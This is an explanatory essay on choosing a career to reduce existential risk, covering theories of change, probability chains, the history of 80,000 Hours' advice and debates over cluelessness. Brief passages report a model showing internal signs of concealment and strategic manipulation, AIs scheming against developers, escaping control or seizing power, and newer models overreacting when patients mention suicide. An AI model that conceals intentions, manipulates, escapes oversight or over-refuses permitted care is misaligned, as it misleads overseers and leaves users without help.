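# Choosing a career to reduce existential risk: theories of change and the record of earlier careers

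## What the choice involves and why its results are hard to see

Some people choose their work to lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. *How to use your career to help reduce existential risk*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists severe pandemics and unaligned artificial intelligence among the dangers to work on, and adds great-power war as a danger that could make the others worse. It suggests work in research, government and nonprofits, or well-paid jobs that allow readers to donate. Much of this advice grew out of effective altruism, which The Standard's *Effective Altruism* describes as a loose movement of people who use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Nobody who takes such a job can observe whether it lowered the risk, so people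 have to judge the choice by other means.

MacKinlay's *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* gives the example of Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who donates roughly a tenth of her income to effective charities. She has saved enough to live on for six months and wonders whether to leave her job for AI safety, the field that tries to prevent disasters from AI. She would lose money and momentum each month she went without a salary. If she stays, she will keep donating.

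Alice could decide by writing down a theory of change, which is an explicit chain of steps from a person's work to a stated result. She might write that she would join a team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, that the tests would catch something the developer had missed, that the developer would then hold the model back, and that the world would be slightly safer. Then she would look for the weak step by asking questions such as whether the team needs another engineer and whether developers act on bad test results. Her donations need a separate chain, in which the money pays for somebody else's work and that work does the good.

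The other way is to look for outcome evidence, which is information about what happened to people who took a given path, in their work and in their lives. Alice would ask how many engineers with six months' savings found a role before the money ran out, what they went on to produce, whether they were glad they had moved, and how their health and marriages fared. She would also ask whether the engineers who did not move kept giving.

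The two sets of questions hardly overlap, and answering one does not settle the other. MacKinlay measures impact in donation-equivalent dollars to put Alice's options on a single scale. But someone still has to estimate how many dollars of donations a year of safety research is worth, and no record of past careers contains that figure.

### What anyone can observe

A career can have three kinds of result: changes in the risk itself; intermediate results, such as jobs, papers, laws and new organisations; and personal results, such as satisfaction, health and relationships.

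Nobody has ever observed existential risk fall because of one person, and a little arithmetic suggests why. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 10 percent if Alice stays in her current job and 9.9999 percent if she moves to one aimed at reducing the risk. If she moves and humanity survives, that outcome was 90 percent likely if her move made no difference and 90.0001 percent likely if it helped. Survival therefore favours the view that she helped by only about one part in a million, which is too little to be useful as evidence. If a catastrophe happens, the evidence is hardly better, and there may be nobody left to examine it. History also runs only once, so nobody can observe what would have happened if Alice had stayed in her old job.

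Intermediate results are much easier to see. 80,000 Hours evaluates its work by tracking how many people significantly change their career plans because of it, and more than 3,000 have told it they did. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, publishes the share of its alumni who work in the field and counts more than 215 research publications and 17,000 citations. The wins described in Rodriguez's *It's still up to us in 2027* include a Californian law that makes the biggest AI companies report how they manage certain risks, and the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give independent evaluators.

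People use measurable results, such as a law or a public report on cyberattack risk, as proxies for risk reduction, which nobody can measure. Anyone can check that the law or report exists, but a person who thinks it makes a catastrophe less likely needs a theory of change to explain how.

Personal results are also visible, at least to the person concerned, and they matter whether or not the work succeeds. There is outcome evidence for intermediate and personal results but none for effects on the risk itself, so every claim about those effects rests on argument.

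A visible achievement can be a misleading guide to how much a person contributed. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the person done something else. 80,000 Hours' *Which careers help the most people?* illustrates it with smallpox. Donald Henderson ran the World Health Organization's elimination programme and often gets the credit. On a list of jobs held, his contribution looks bigger than that of Viktor Zhdanov, who had lobbied the organisation to start the programme. But the programme already existed when Henderson joined and would probably have succeeded under someone else. Without Zhdanov, according to the guide, elimination would have come much later or possibly not at all.

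Averages can also mislead, because in many fields a few people account for much of the total achievement. Todd's *Your most important decision* cites a study of leaders across a range of fields in which the top 10 percent of performers made about half of the contributions. Academic citations are even more uneven, and the 80,000 Hours guide reports that most papers have one citation while the top 0.01 percent have over 1,000. Neither figure comes from work on existential risk, and citations are only a proxy for achievement. If AI safety follows a similar pattern, though, Alice could learn from the typical engineer's story roughly what to expect for herself, but rather little about the value of the gamble, because much of that value would come from a small chance of an unusually large success. A few dozen career histories could easily include none of these rare successes.

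### Who gives advice and training

80,000 Hours is named after the length of a working life, counted as 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year over 40 years. It publishes guides and a podcast, runs a job board, and gives one-on-one advice, all for free. By early 2026 its advisers had spoken to over 7,500 people. It has more than 50 staff. Most of its money comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic foundation that also funds some organisations where its readers might work, as Rodriguez discloses.

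MATS is a fellowship, a funded programme of a few months that trains newcomers and pairs them with mentors. Its announcement for winter 2027 describes twelve weeks of research on AI alignment, security and governance, mainly in Berkeley and London. Some fellows get an extension of six months or more. Mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and from independent research groups. Fellows receive $6,400 a month, a computing budget, and housing, meals and travel. The programme is small compared with the audience for career advice. Its summer 2026 cohort, the largest up to then, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. If Alice got in, she could test the work for three months without touching her savings.

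### How the advice changed

Around 2010, the standard suggestion was to earn money and give it away. Lifeboat Foundation's *Existential Risk Reduction Career Network* (2010) invited people to take a relatively well-paid job and donate substantially to organisations working on existential risk, including the foundation itself. Members would advise one another on careers and on getting hired. The theory of change was that these organisations needed money and a group of donors could supply a substantial share of it.

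Ben Todd and William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in 2011, as they were about to graduate from Oxford, and coined the term "earning to give" for taking a well-paid job in order to donate more. MacAskill (2013) argued in *To save the world, don't get a job at a charity* for going into finance and donating a good part of the pay to the most cost-effective charities. The organisation's guide still includes a 2012 comparison in which a Google engineer earning $250,000 could live on half and donate the other half, covering nearly the whole pay of two nonprofit chief executives at $65,000 each.

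By 2015 the organisation had largely changed its mind about earning to give. 80,000 Hours (2015) reported a straw poll of four staff members, who were asked what share of altruistic graduates, if open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. They answered 10, 15, 15 and 20 percent. One reason was that effective altruist organisations were reporting that they lacked talented people more than money, and Good Ventures, a foundation with billions of dollars, was looking for ways to spend it. Another was that some people earning to give could already pay several salaries each, which weakened the case for sending many more people down the same path. In the same post, the organisation said it regretted how heavily it had promoted the idea in its early days.

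Hurford disagreed in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people*, suggesting that the share who should earn to give was closer to 50 percent and perhaps as high as 80, though he had little confidence in the figure. Nottingham continues the debate in *A rapid response to Celeste re E2G*, which answers a blogger who thinks that earning to give should be close to the default for effective altruists who are neither geniuses nor saints. Nottingham argues that transformative AI is coming soon and that Anthropic's employees will shortly have billions to give away, so money will be less scarce than good ways to spend it. 80,000 Hours now treats earning to give mostly as a baseline that its other recommendations should beat.

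AI moved to the centre more gradually. 80,000 Hours had ranked it as the most pressing problem since 2016, but continued to cover many others. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would put its proactive effort into artificial general intelligence (AGI) and do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. It reasoned that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade and that laws and norms were not yet settled. It acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" that might not succeed. Early in 2026 its staff edited the page, replacing "AGI by 2030" with "AGI within the next decade", because they had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035. On 30 November 2026, 80,000 Hours published Rodriguez's appeal to switch to AI safety immediately, which argued that 2027 might be the last year in which most people could make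 a difference.

So the recommended path changed twice in about fifteen years, while a career lasts forty. In its 2015 and 2025 explanations, 80,000 Hours mostly cited the state of the world, specifically how much money there was and how near AGI seemed. It mentioned only once how people who had followed the earlier advice had fared, in the remark about successful donors.

### One decision, ten years on

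Julia Wise made a career choice at the start of this period and wrote about it before and after. In 2011 she was 26, halfway through social work school, and giving away her whole income while her husband's covered their expenses. In *Career choice for a utilitarian giver*, posted on the forum LessWrong, she calculated that becoming a psychiatrist would double her lifetime earnings even after the cost of medical school. She could then give about $2 million more, enough to save 2,500 lives at $800 each. A commenter traced the $800 figure to a review of VillageReach, a vaccination charity, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, which put the cost of averting a child's death at about $545. GiveWell could start from the number of children immunised, but nobody estimating the value of work on existential risk has a comparable count.

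"No amount of inconvenience on my part compares with that many lives," Wise wrote. But the same post also contained evidence about how the choice might turn out, and most of it weighed against medical school. She cited a study in which 51 percent of married psychiatry students divorced during or after medical school, roughly double the ordinary risk for her and her spouse. She had suffered bouts of depression and feared burning out over nine years of training. Her earnings as a psychiatrist would take about 18 years to overtake those of a social worker. In May 2012 she reported that she had decided against medical school because she thought she would hate it.

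In *Snapshot of a career choice 10 years ago* (2021), Wise recalled that she had stayed in social work believing she was doing something seriously wrong. Four years after that decision, the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, wanted someone to do community work and was willing to hire remotely. Wise got the job and came to think she was much more useful there than she could have been in social work or by earning to give. A few people had suggested movement building to her in 2011, but neither she nor her adviser, from the project that later became 80,000 Hours, took it seriously enough. She now calls the figure of 2,500 lives "pretty far wrong". She also suspects that her blog did more good than her donations, though she cannot quantify this.

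This is a single case, and it was more likely to be written up because it ended well. It also doesn't show what Wise would have achieved as a psychiatrist. Still, her calculation compared two careers with some care but left out the one she ended up in, and a more accurate calculation of those two would not have fixed that omission.

Wise used both methods in one post, and few people defend using either alone. In its guide to existential risk careers, 80,000 Hours tells readers to think hard about the case for impact, then weigh how well a role suits them, what they could fall back on, and how it would fit their personal life. In a podcast episode, the organisation's advisers discuss what they have learned from seeing how advisees' careers turned out, including whether the changes went well. Even Rodriguez, whose appeal rests on an argument about the next year or so, repeats the advisers'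 observation that many people drop out once they see how much work a switch takes.

Detailed records are harder to find than arguments. Commenting on Wise's retrospective, Ryan Carey asked for a book of worked examples of career decisions, each reporting what had happened in similar cases. Todd agreed that more case studies would be great but said 80,000 Hours was unlikely to prioritize them for at least a year because it was focusing on material that would attract new readers.

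## How to reason from a theory of change

A theory of change is easier to build backwards, from the result to the job. A person first names a risk and an event that would lower it, then works out who could cause that event, what those people lack, and how a particular job would supply it. Someone who starts from the job may ask only whether it is related to the risk, which is true of nearly every job at a safety organisation.

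Alice might begin the steps by choosing a narrower risk than "AI", which is too broad to plan around. She picks the risk that a company releases a model able to help somebody make a biological weapon. The risk would fall if the company found that ability before release and removed it. Only the company's managers can hold a model back, unless a law gives a regulator that power. Alice believes that the managers lack reliable tests for the ability, and that the outside team writing such tests lacks engineers. Her job would be to write tests for that team.

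Any of these answers could be wrong, and some errors would change which work Alice should choose. If the managers already have good tests and ignore the results, another test will not help, and she should consider work on laws or company policy. 80,000 Hours suggests asking experts what most holds back progress on an issue and how one might contribute. Alice should include people who have worked at the company, since the testing team has its own reasons for wanting another engineer.

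BlueDot Impact's *What makes a good AI safety plan* sets a similar standard for plans that cover the whole field. BlueDot, a London startup that runs AI safety courses, wants a plan to answer "who does what, when, how and why?" The "why" includes the motives of everyone who has to act, and BlueDot generally rules out plans that require people to take major steps against their own interests. Alice's chain is most likely to fail this check in the middle, where a company gives up revenue because of an outsider's test. She needs a reason the company would do that, such as fear of a lawsuit.

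### Comparing jobs instead of causes

People often choose between careers by comparing causes, asking which problem is bigger, more neglected or easier to make progress on. Mark Xu, an AI alignment researcher, thinks these questions are useful but too abstract to settle the choice. Xu imagines someone equally suited to biosecurity research and to building the effective altruism community. For biosecurity, this person should ask whether they would do a PhD and, if so, where, with which adviser and on what topic. For community building, they should ask which organisation they would work for, which events they would run and why.

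Xu argues that the average value of work in a field matters to an individual only as a clue to the value of their own work. The average becomes less useful as they learn more about what they themselves would do. In Xu's example of a sufficiently detailed story, a person joins a research group that studies how lasers could neutralise viruses, so that people could stop a future pandemic without waiting for a vaccine. Xu sees it as an advantage that such a story is hard to write, because a person who cannot write one probably does not know what biosecurity researchers do.

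The advice suits generalists less well. Someone who expects to move between hiring, operations and writing cannot describe the work they will be doing in five years, and may gain more from seeing many openings than from studying one closely. Nobody has time to write a detailed story for every job in every field, so people still need a rough comparison of causes to decide where to look first.

### A chain with numbers

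Once the steps are specific, Alice can attach a probability to each. The figures here are invented.

| Step | Chance, if all earlier steps have happened | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The testing team hires Alice before her savings run out | 0.5 | 50% |
| She builds a test that nobody else would have built in time | 0.3 | 15% |
| The test reveals a dangerous ability that the company had missed | 0.4 | 6% |
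| The company delays the release to deal with it | 0.5 | 3% |
| The fix works | 0.6 | 1.8% |

Each of these steps is plausible, but the chance that all of them happen is only 1.8 percent. To estimate her effect on existential risk, Alice must also guess how much a single fix of this kind lowers the chance of catastrophe, which is much harder to defend than her other five guesses. If she guesses one in 100,000, her expected contribution is a reduction of 1.8 in ten million.

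Small errors compound quickly because the steps are multiplied together. If Alice raises every step by half, to 0.75, 0.45, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, the result is 13.7 percent, about 7.6 times (1.5⁵) her original figure. If she lowers every step by a third, the result is 0.24 percent. So an optimist and a pessimist who differ by a factor of 2.25 on each step differ by a factor of almost 58 on the whole chain.

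Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps. The fourth row, for example, should give the chance that a company delays a release after a test has revealed a dangerous ability. Alice might believe that companies delay only one release in twenty, but that figure includes all the releases for which no test found anything, so the probability for the fourth row could be much higher.

Conditional probabilities matter most when several steps share a cause. For example, half of all companies might have managers who take safety seriously and always give testers good access and act on bad results, while managers at the other half do neither. Good access and action on bad results would then each have a 50 percent chance. Multiplying the two gives 25 percent, but the chance of both is 50 percent, because a company that gives good access is certain to act on bad results.

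The 1.8 percent is also only the chance that this particular sequence happens. It leaves out other ways Alice might do good, such as training a colleague who later writes a better test, and any harm her work might do.

Alice can still use the chain to compare similar jobs, because she can ignore the steps that the jobs share. Suppose a government team tests the same models. It hires slowly, so her chance of getting in before her money runs out is only 0.2, but it gives engineers more freedom, so her chance of building a test that nobody else would have built is 0.5. If the third step stays at 0.4, she has a 4 percent chance of revealing a dangerous ability there, compared with 6 percent at the first team. She can prefer the first team without estimating how often companies delay releases or how often fixes work, as long as companies would treat both teams' findings alike. If a finding from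 the government team led to a delay 80 percent of the time, the government job would be slightly better, with a 3.2 percent chance of causing a delay, compared with 3 percent at the first team.

Comparing either job with staying put and donating is harder, since the chains may have no steps in common.

### Weighing the size of a risk against one's ability to reduce it

Alice's chain takes one risk as given. Someone choosing between risks also has to consider how large each one is and how much they could do about it. 80,000 Hours treats impact as roughly the product of how pressing an issue is and how much a person can contribute to it. The forum post *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* works through a precise version of the problem.

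In the model, several independent risks could each end the world. Let p be the probability that a given risk does so, and let d be the amount by which a person could lower p by spending a whole career on that risk. The world survives only if it escapes every risk, so the chance of survival is the product of all the (1 − p) terms. A career spent on one risk raises its term from 1 − p to 1 − p + d, which multiplies the chance of survival by 1 + d/(1 − p). The best career is the one with the largest d/(1 − p).

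The post's example sets p, the probability that a risk ends the world, at 0.9 for AI, 0.1 for biological risks and 0.01 for asteroids. The chance of surviving all three is then 8.9 percent. A person who could reduce any one of these risks by one percentage point would add about 0.9 points to the chance of survival by working on AI, but only 0.1 by working on biological risks. This is because preventing a pandemic achieves nothing if AI ends the world anyway, which has a 90 percent chance of happening in this example. To justify working on biological risks instead, the person would have to be nine times better at reducing them than at reducing the risk from AI.

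The result depends on strong assumptions. Survival counts as 1 and extinction as 0, regardless of when the world ends or how good life is if it survives. Each career is assumed to lower only one risk, and the risks are assumed to be independent. The rule still works if the person is unsure about p and d and uses their averages, but only if the uncertainty about one risk is unrelated to the uncertainty about another. A commenter doubted that these uncertainties are unrelated, because the chance of recovering after civilisation collapses affects many risks. The author replied that uncertainty about AI is probably unrelated to uncertainty about pandemics.

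The conclusion changes a lot with less extreme probabilities. In a thread of short forum posts, *Ajeya's Quick takes*, Ajeya (2025) put existential risk at about 20 to 30 percent from AI and 1 to 3 percent from biological causes. On those figures, a person would need to be only 1.2 to 1.4 times better at reducing biological risk than AI risk to justify working on biological risk. In this model, the size of a risk hardly matters unless the risk is close to certain.

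That sounds wrong because the model measures ability in percentage points, and taking a point off a risk of 25 percent is probably much easier than taking one off a risk of 2 percent. It may be more natural to ask what share of each risk a person could remove, and to compare the risks by multiplying that share by p/(1 − p). On Ajeya's figures, the share of the biological risk a person could remove would then have to be between 8 and 42 times the share of the AI risk they could remove.

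Ajeya nevertheless thought that a number of generalists should probably switch from AI to biosecurity. Ajeya argued that biosecurity is much more neglected and has plenty of straightforward work that could greatly reduce the risk, such as detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and developing sterilisation technology. Such work is harder to find in AI, especially outside technical research, and the theories of change are less clear. Ajeya did not say whether the advantage is as large as eightfold, and relied on a colleague's estimate of the biological risk.

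The two risks are also hard to separate. In the replies, Ajeya guessed that the biological figure included people using AI to design pathogens but excluded an AI that used a biological weapon to seize power. Better defences against disease could help in both cases, but the model doesn't account for work that lowers both risks. Another person in the thread objected that percentages of existential risk leave out the value of making a future with AI better. The model leaves this out too, because it gives every surviving world the same score.

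### A guess to test

Few people can fill in a chain like Alice's before they have worked in a field. In *Theory of change as a hypothesis*, Lynette Bye calls this a catch-22. If a person knows exactly what needs doing, most people with similar or greater experience know it too, and one of them is probably already doing it. Others are less likely to be doing work that nobody yet knows is needed, but then the person has to guess what that work is.

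Bye suggests making the guess anyway and treating it as a hypothesis. Her example is a first-year university student who wants to work on climate change. One hypothesis is that the student will study policy, work for a member of Congress and eventually write climate legislation. Another is that they will study business, join a solar company and later start one that makes cheaper panels. Bye concedes that neither plan is likely to work as written. But the student can use the two plans to decide what to find out and what to try, such as taking a policy class, shadowing a congressional staffer and interning at a solar company. A student with no hypothesis would probably do what everyone else was doing and end up competing with a dozen applicants who had nearly identical CVs.

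The catch-22 is less strict than it sounds, because people often don't move quickly into work once somebody has identified it. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* describes developing talent and infrastructure for the field as badly neglected, because many qualified people prefer to do the research or policy work themselves. Some of the most promising roles are hard to fill even though 80,000 Hours recommends them publicly. But neglect alone is a poor guide, since some jobs have no takers because they are not worth doing. A hypothesis has to explain why the work matters as well as why nobody is doing it.

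Some experimental evidence suggests that this way of working helps, though it comes from business. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four randomised trials from Milan, Turin and London, covering 759 firms. The researchers taught some founders to state a theory of the problem they were solving, derive hypotheses from it and test them. These founders were more likely to abandon their ideas. They were also more likely to make one or two radical changes of direction, and less likely to make none or more than two. In supplementary analyses, that pattern was associated with better performance. Camuffo and colleagues count abandoning an idea as a good result, because it frees the founder to do something more promising.

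The benefit may have come from the testing alone. *Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?* (Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct comparison, an experiment with agribusiness entrepreneurs in Tanzania. Some learned to use both theory and evidence, and others learned to use evidence alone. The businesses of the first group did better afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues conjecture that a theory helped the owners coordinate changes to several parts of the business.

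A founder, however, soon learns whether customers will pay. Alice can learn fairly soon whether a team will hire her and whether her tests find anything, but she will never learn how much she lowered existential risk. The trials therefore support testing the early steps of a chain but provide little evidence about the last one. They also suggest that it is sensible to change course when a step fails its test, but not to start again every month.

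Karla Still (2026), in *You can use theories of change for career planning too*, observes that organisations routinely write theories of change but that individuals planning careers rarely seem to. Still tried a format that takes under half an hour in a workshop for 40 to 50 people, most of whom had probably never heard of effective altruism. BlueDot Impact's *Personal Theory of Impact* takes at least 20 hours over two weeks. Participants write a brief of one or two pages on what they would do with six months of full-time work, and why. They also keep a log of the people they spoke to, the things they tried and what they learned. For someone in Alice's position, the log may be more useful than the brief, because it records which of her guesses still seemed right after she talked to somebody who does the work.

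### Why not simply copy people who succeeded?

The case for Alice reasoning from a theory of change, rather than copying people who have done well in AI safety, starts from the claim that the problem is new and so has few precedents. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* points out that history gives fairly accurate estimates of the risk from natural dangers such as asteroids. There is no such history for AI vastly more capable than humans. Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century* likens preparing for it to planning for first contact with extraterrestrials, and adds that this is barely an analogy.

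This is a good reason to distrust precedent at the end of a chain, but a weaker one at the beginning. Nobody has yet had to control an AI far more capable than humans, whereas many engineers have changed fields on limited savings, and many outside inspectors have tried to make a company act on bad news. Alice can look for precedents for her first and fourth steps and rely on argument only where she finds none.

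Neglected work also has few past successes, however valuable it is, because few people have done it. 80,000 Hours says that many of the issues it recommends are poorly understood partly because so few people work on them, and that this is also part of their appeal. Someone who insisted on a record of success would systematically avoid these issues. Julia Wise came close to doing this in 2011, when she weighed only established professions. But a bad path that everyone has sensibly avoided has no record of success either. Alice shouldn't count the missing record against a path, but she still needs a positive argument for taking it.

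Copying can also lead people into crowded work. By the time a success is visible, others have seen it too, and the success itself may have met the need. Some early donors who earned to give did very well, but a newcomer who copied them in 2015 would probably have added less. How much less depends on the work. A tenth good engineer on a testing team may be nearly as useful as the ninth, and a crowded field can still be short of people with a particular skill. So Alice should ask what the next person would add, which she can't tell from how many people are in a field or how successful they have been.

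The remaining advantage of an explicit argument is that other people can criticise it. If Alice says that AI safety feels promising, a friend can only agree or disagree, but a friend who sees her table can tell her that the team already has somebody writing the same test, and she can change the second row. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) says that chains of this kind make assumptions transparent, which helps people discuss them and find ideas that conventional thinking would miss. Criticism matters particularly in AI safety because informed people disagree so much. Cold Takes warns that almost any job in the field will look useless or harmful to somebody, and recommends either forming one's own view of the main risks or working for leaders whose judgement one trusts.

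### Whether precise chains give false confidence

GiveWell also makes the main objection to chains, which is that one missing or badly estimated step can ruin the result. Its example is the economist Robin Hanson's argument for having one's body frozen after death in the hope of revival. Hanson listed ten conditions and gave each a probability between 50 and 80 percent, which implies an overall chance between 0.1 and 11 percent. If one of the ten really had a probability of one in 100,000, or if Hanson had overlooked an unlikely eleventh condition, the estimate would be far too high, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

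Discounting speculative estimates does not necessarily help, because a large enough estimate can outweigh any reasonable discount. GiveWell imagines an analyst comparing a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research towards space colonisation. The analyst cuts the estimate for the second charity by 95 percent for being speculative, then by 75, 80 and 95 percent for other weaknesses, leaving 1/8,000 of the original. The second charity still comes out ahead because the analyst valued space colonisation so highly. It is easy to make the same mistake with existential risk, since almost any chance of saving humanity looks large when multiplied by everyone who might ever live.

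GiveWell looks at a decision from several perspectives, such as expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits how much any uncertain one can count. It prefers this method for reaching decisions, though it considers chains better for generating and discussing ideas. That seems right for careers too, so Alice should not resign on the basis of the 1.8 percent figure.

She can use the chain to decide what to investigate, which requires much less accuracy. Suppose she judges that her donations do as much good as a 1 percent chance of the fix she hopes for. Moving then looks better, at 1.8 percent, but a 44 percent drop in any one of the five probabilities would make the two options equal. So she looks for the step where an error of that size is most likely and easiest to detect. Moving would look worse than staying if the second step, her 0.3 chance of building a test that nobody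 else would have built, fell below 0.17. She can check it by asking the head of the testing team what the team would do if it could not hire her. If the head says another strong applicant would start on the same test the following month, that phone call gives her enough reason to stay where she is, at least for now. The first step is also easy to check, since she can apply before she resigns.

Checking the fourth step would take more effort, because Alice would have to find cases in which outside testers reported a dangerous ability and then find out what the companies did. She could not learn the value of a single fix this way, and she needs that number to compare the fix with her donations. If the early steps hold up and her decision still depends on her guess at that number, stating the guess more precisely will not help. She should then treat the two options as roughly equal in impact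 and choose between them on other grounds.

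## Why a plausible theory of change can be wrong unnoticed

Alice can test the early steps of her chain, but she might never notice an error in the later ones. She could join the testing team, write excellent tests, see every large AI company use them, and still not reduce the risk. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), a forum post that Luc Brinkman co-wrote, calls this hidden failure, where a project does no good and the people running it do not realise.

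### Popular work that does not help

The post treats impact as adoption multiplied by effectiveness. Adoption means that people use what a project produces, and effectiveness means that this use lowers the risk. An ordinary company needs only adoption, because its goal is paying customers. But a safety project can gain users, citations and funding for years without lowering the risk. Because the two factors multiply, wide adoption makes a harmful project worse. For example, if Alice's test misses a dangerous ability and reassures managers who would otherwise have been careful, it does more damage when ten companies use it than when one does.

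People can fail by working on the wrong problem, choosing a solution that is technically new but doesn't help, or carrying out a good idea badly. As an example of the first error, Brinkman's post gives research on AI fairness when the main danger is an AI with goals its developers did not intend. Colleagues will usually notice bad execution, but the other two errors can look like excellent work, because a reviewer can confirm that a paper's methods are sound without asking whether the work makes anybody safer.

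Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who has worked on AI safety for four years, found such a gap by accident while giving a workshop talk in Paris. The first half of the talk covered how AI could cause a catastrophe, and the second covered interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Someone in the audience asked what the point of the research was. Segerie had been telling people for months that they could work on interpretability, but had no answer that convinced even Segerie. Later, Segerie reasoned backwards from a catastrophe to the work, could not connect the two, and moved into policy.

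Still, interpretability may well help reduce the risk. Anthropic has used it on early versions of its Claude Mythos model and found internal signs of concealment and strategic manipulation in episodes where the model's visible reasoning left its intentions unclear. But Segerie had been recommending the work without knowing of a connection to the risk, and nothing in the daily routine of research had revealed this gap.

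A commenter on Brinkman's post described what may be a case of safety work that was adopted but failed. The commenter, who uses language models in health care, says newer models look better behaved in tests but overreact whenever a patient mentions suicide, so the application still runs on older ones. This is one user's impression, but a developer who looked only at test scores would count the change as an improvement.

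In reply to a worry raised in the same post, Brinkman argues that imperfect predictions are still useful. Experienced people can often say why a particular project is unlikely to matter, and since the field has no agreed approach to follow, newcomers need to think harder about impact. Another commenter doubted that impact is always harder to achieve than profit, because far more people are trying to get rich, which may leave better opportunities to reduce risk untaken. That is a fair point about finding opportunities, but it doesn't help people notice failure, because a company that earns nothing eventually closes, whereas a useless safety project can continue for as long as its funders like it.

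Alice can at least decide in advance what she would expect to see if companies used her tests and the tests made no difference. One sign would be a series of bad results followed by releases on schedule. If she can't think of any such sign, she can learn very little from the number of companies using her tests.

### The chance of making things worse

People can unknowingly raise the risk they meant to lower, which is worse than wasting their effort. They may not know whether their total effect is good or bad, a problem known as sign uncertainty. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who now works at Anthropic, discussed it in a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether someone on a well-defined safety project could be 60 percent confident of helping, or whether the odds were more like 51 to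 49. Karnofsky thought the odds were "worse than 51/49", and that they will get closer to 50 percent as people discover more considerations.

Brinkman's post paraphrases this as a 49 percent chance that Karnofsky is making things worse, but Karnofsky gave no such figure for himself. He said that he has to live with the possibility that his total impact will be negative, and in the same answer he called AI safety a great cause to work in. But according to the post, Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025 because of similar doubts.

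Karnofsky gives examples of how work that sounds plainly good could do harm. A technique for detecting whether an AI is scheming against its developers might draw people away from another approach that would have worked. It might work but convince everyone that the problem is closer to solved than it is. A small group might use it to keep an AI obedient while they seize power. Even a researcher who does excellent work might irritate the wrong person at the wrong time.

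He thinks AI is worse in this respect than global health, where nearly everybody wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases. In AI, some people want a few well-regulated projects, to reduce the chance that an AI escapes control. Others want many projects, so that no group of humans can use AI to dominate the rest. Most policy work moves the world towards one of these and away from the other.

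Uncertainty about whether a job helps or harms can greatly reduce its expected value. Suppose Alice's work, if it matters at all, has a 51 percent chance of doing good worth V and a 49 percent chance of doing an equal amount of harm. Its expected value is 0.51V − 0.49V, or 0.02V, which is 2 percent of its value if she were sure to help. At 60 to 40, it would be 20 percent. Her chain implied an expected reduction in existential risk of 1.8 in ten million, which falls to 3.6 in a billion at 51 to 49.

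This result depends heavily on the assumption that the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit. If the harm were only half as large, Alice would keep 26.5 percent of the apparent value. If it were 5 percent larger than the benefit, the expected value would be slightly below zero. So she has to estimate how bad the bad outcome would be as well as how likely it is, and a precise-looking ratio such as 51 to 49 gives only the likelihood.

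The ratio also depends on how far ahead Alice looks. Wiblin thought 60 to 40 was reasonable for effects over the next 20 to 50 years, although he expected most of the work to make no difference either way. Karnofsky partly agreed, but pointed out that people usually enter the field to affect the very long run. He said that giving out malaria bed nets is also close to 50/50 when judged by its effects on all future generations. Alice therefore has to judge the new job and her donations over the same period, rather than apply the discount only to the job.

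Wiblin found it odd that each safety worker could be almost as likely to do harm as good when doubling the whole field seemed clearly good. Karnofsky answered that a larger sample has less noise. Suppose 1,000 people each have an independent 51 percent chance of doing one unit of good and a 49 percent chance of doing one unit of harm. The chance that they do more good than harm as a group is about 73 percent, and for 10,000 people it is about 98 percent. This is some comfort to a funder, but it doesn't raise the expected value of each person's work. The higher odds also depend on people's mistakes being independent. If the success of all 10,000 depends on the same assumption, the chance for the whole group is still 51 percent.

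### Cluelessness

Philosophers have raised a similar doubt about ordinary acts. James Lenman argued against consequentialism, the view that only consequences determine whether an act is right, on the grounds that people have almost no idea what the actual consequences of their acts will be. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, illustrates this with someone who helps an old lady across the road. The delay changes where both of them are for the rest of the day, and so slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that night. Even a few seconds' delay almost certainly means that they conceive a different child. The consequences of helping her then include everything that child does and the absence of everything the other child would have done.

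Greaves thinks such effects do not fade over time, because the number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation. We also can't assume that the effects will cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will typically be around 80 units away from zero, and that distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. Greaves accepts that nobody can be much more than 50 percent confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than walking on.

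She answers that people do not need that confidence, because they can choose the act with the higher expected value. For effects like these, they have no reason to think that stopping, rather than walking on, leads to the better child. If they give the two possibilities equal probability, the unforeseeable effects cancel out, and they can compare the acts by their foreseeable effects alone.

Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, by which people assign equal probabilities when their evidence favours neither side. Without limits, the principle leads to contradictions. For example, someone may know only that a friend will take a book from a shelf. The probability that the book is red is one half if the possibilities are divided into red and not red, but one tenth if they are divided into ten colours. Greaves accepts that this is a problem but thinks it is far less serious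 in cases like the old lady's than Lenman supposes.

Greaves does not think it covers every case. Sometimes people have substantial reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and no clear way to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness and considers it especially pressing for effective altruists. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

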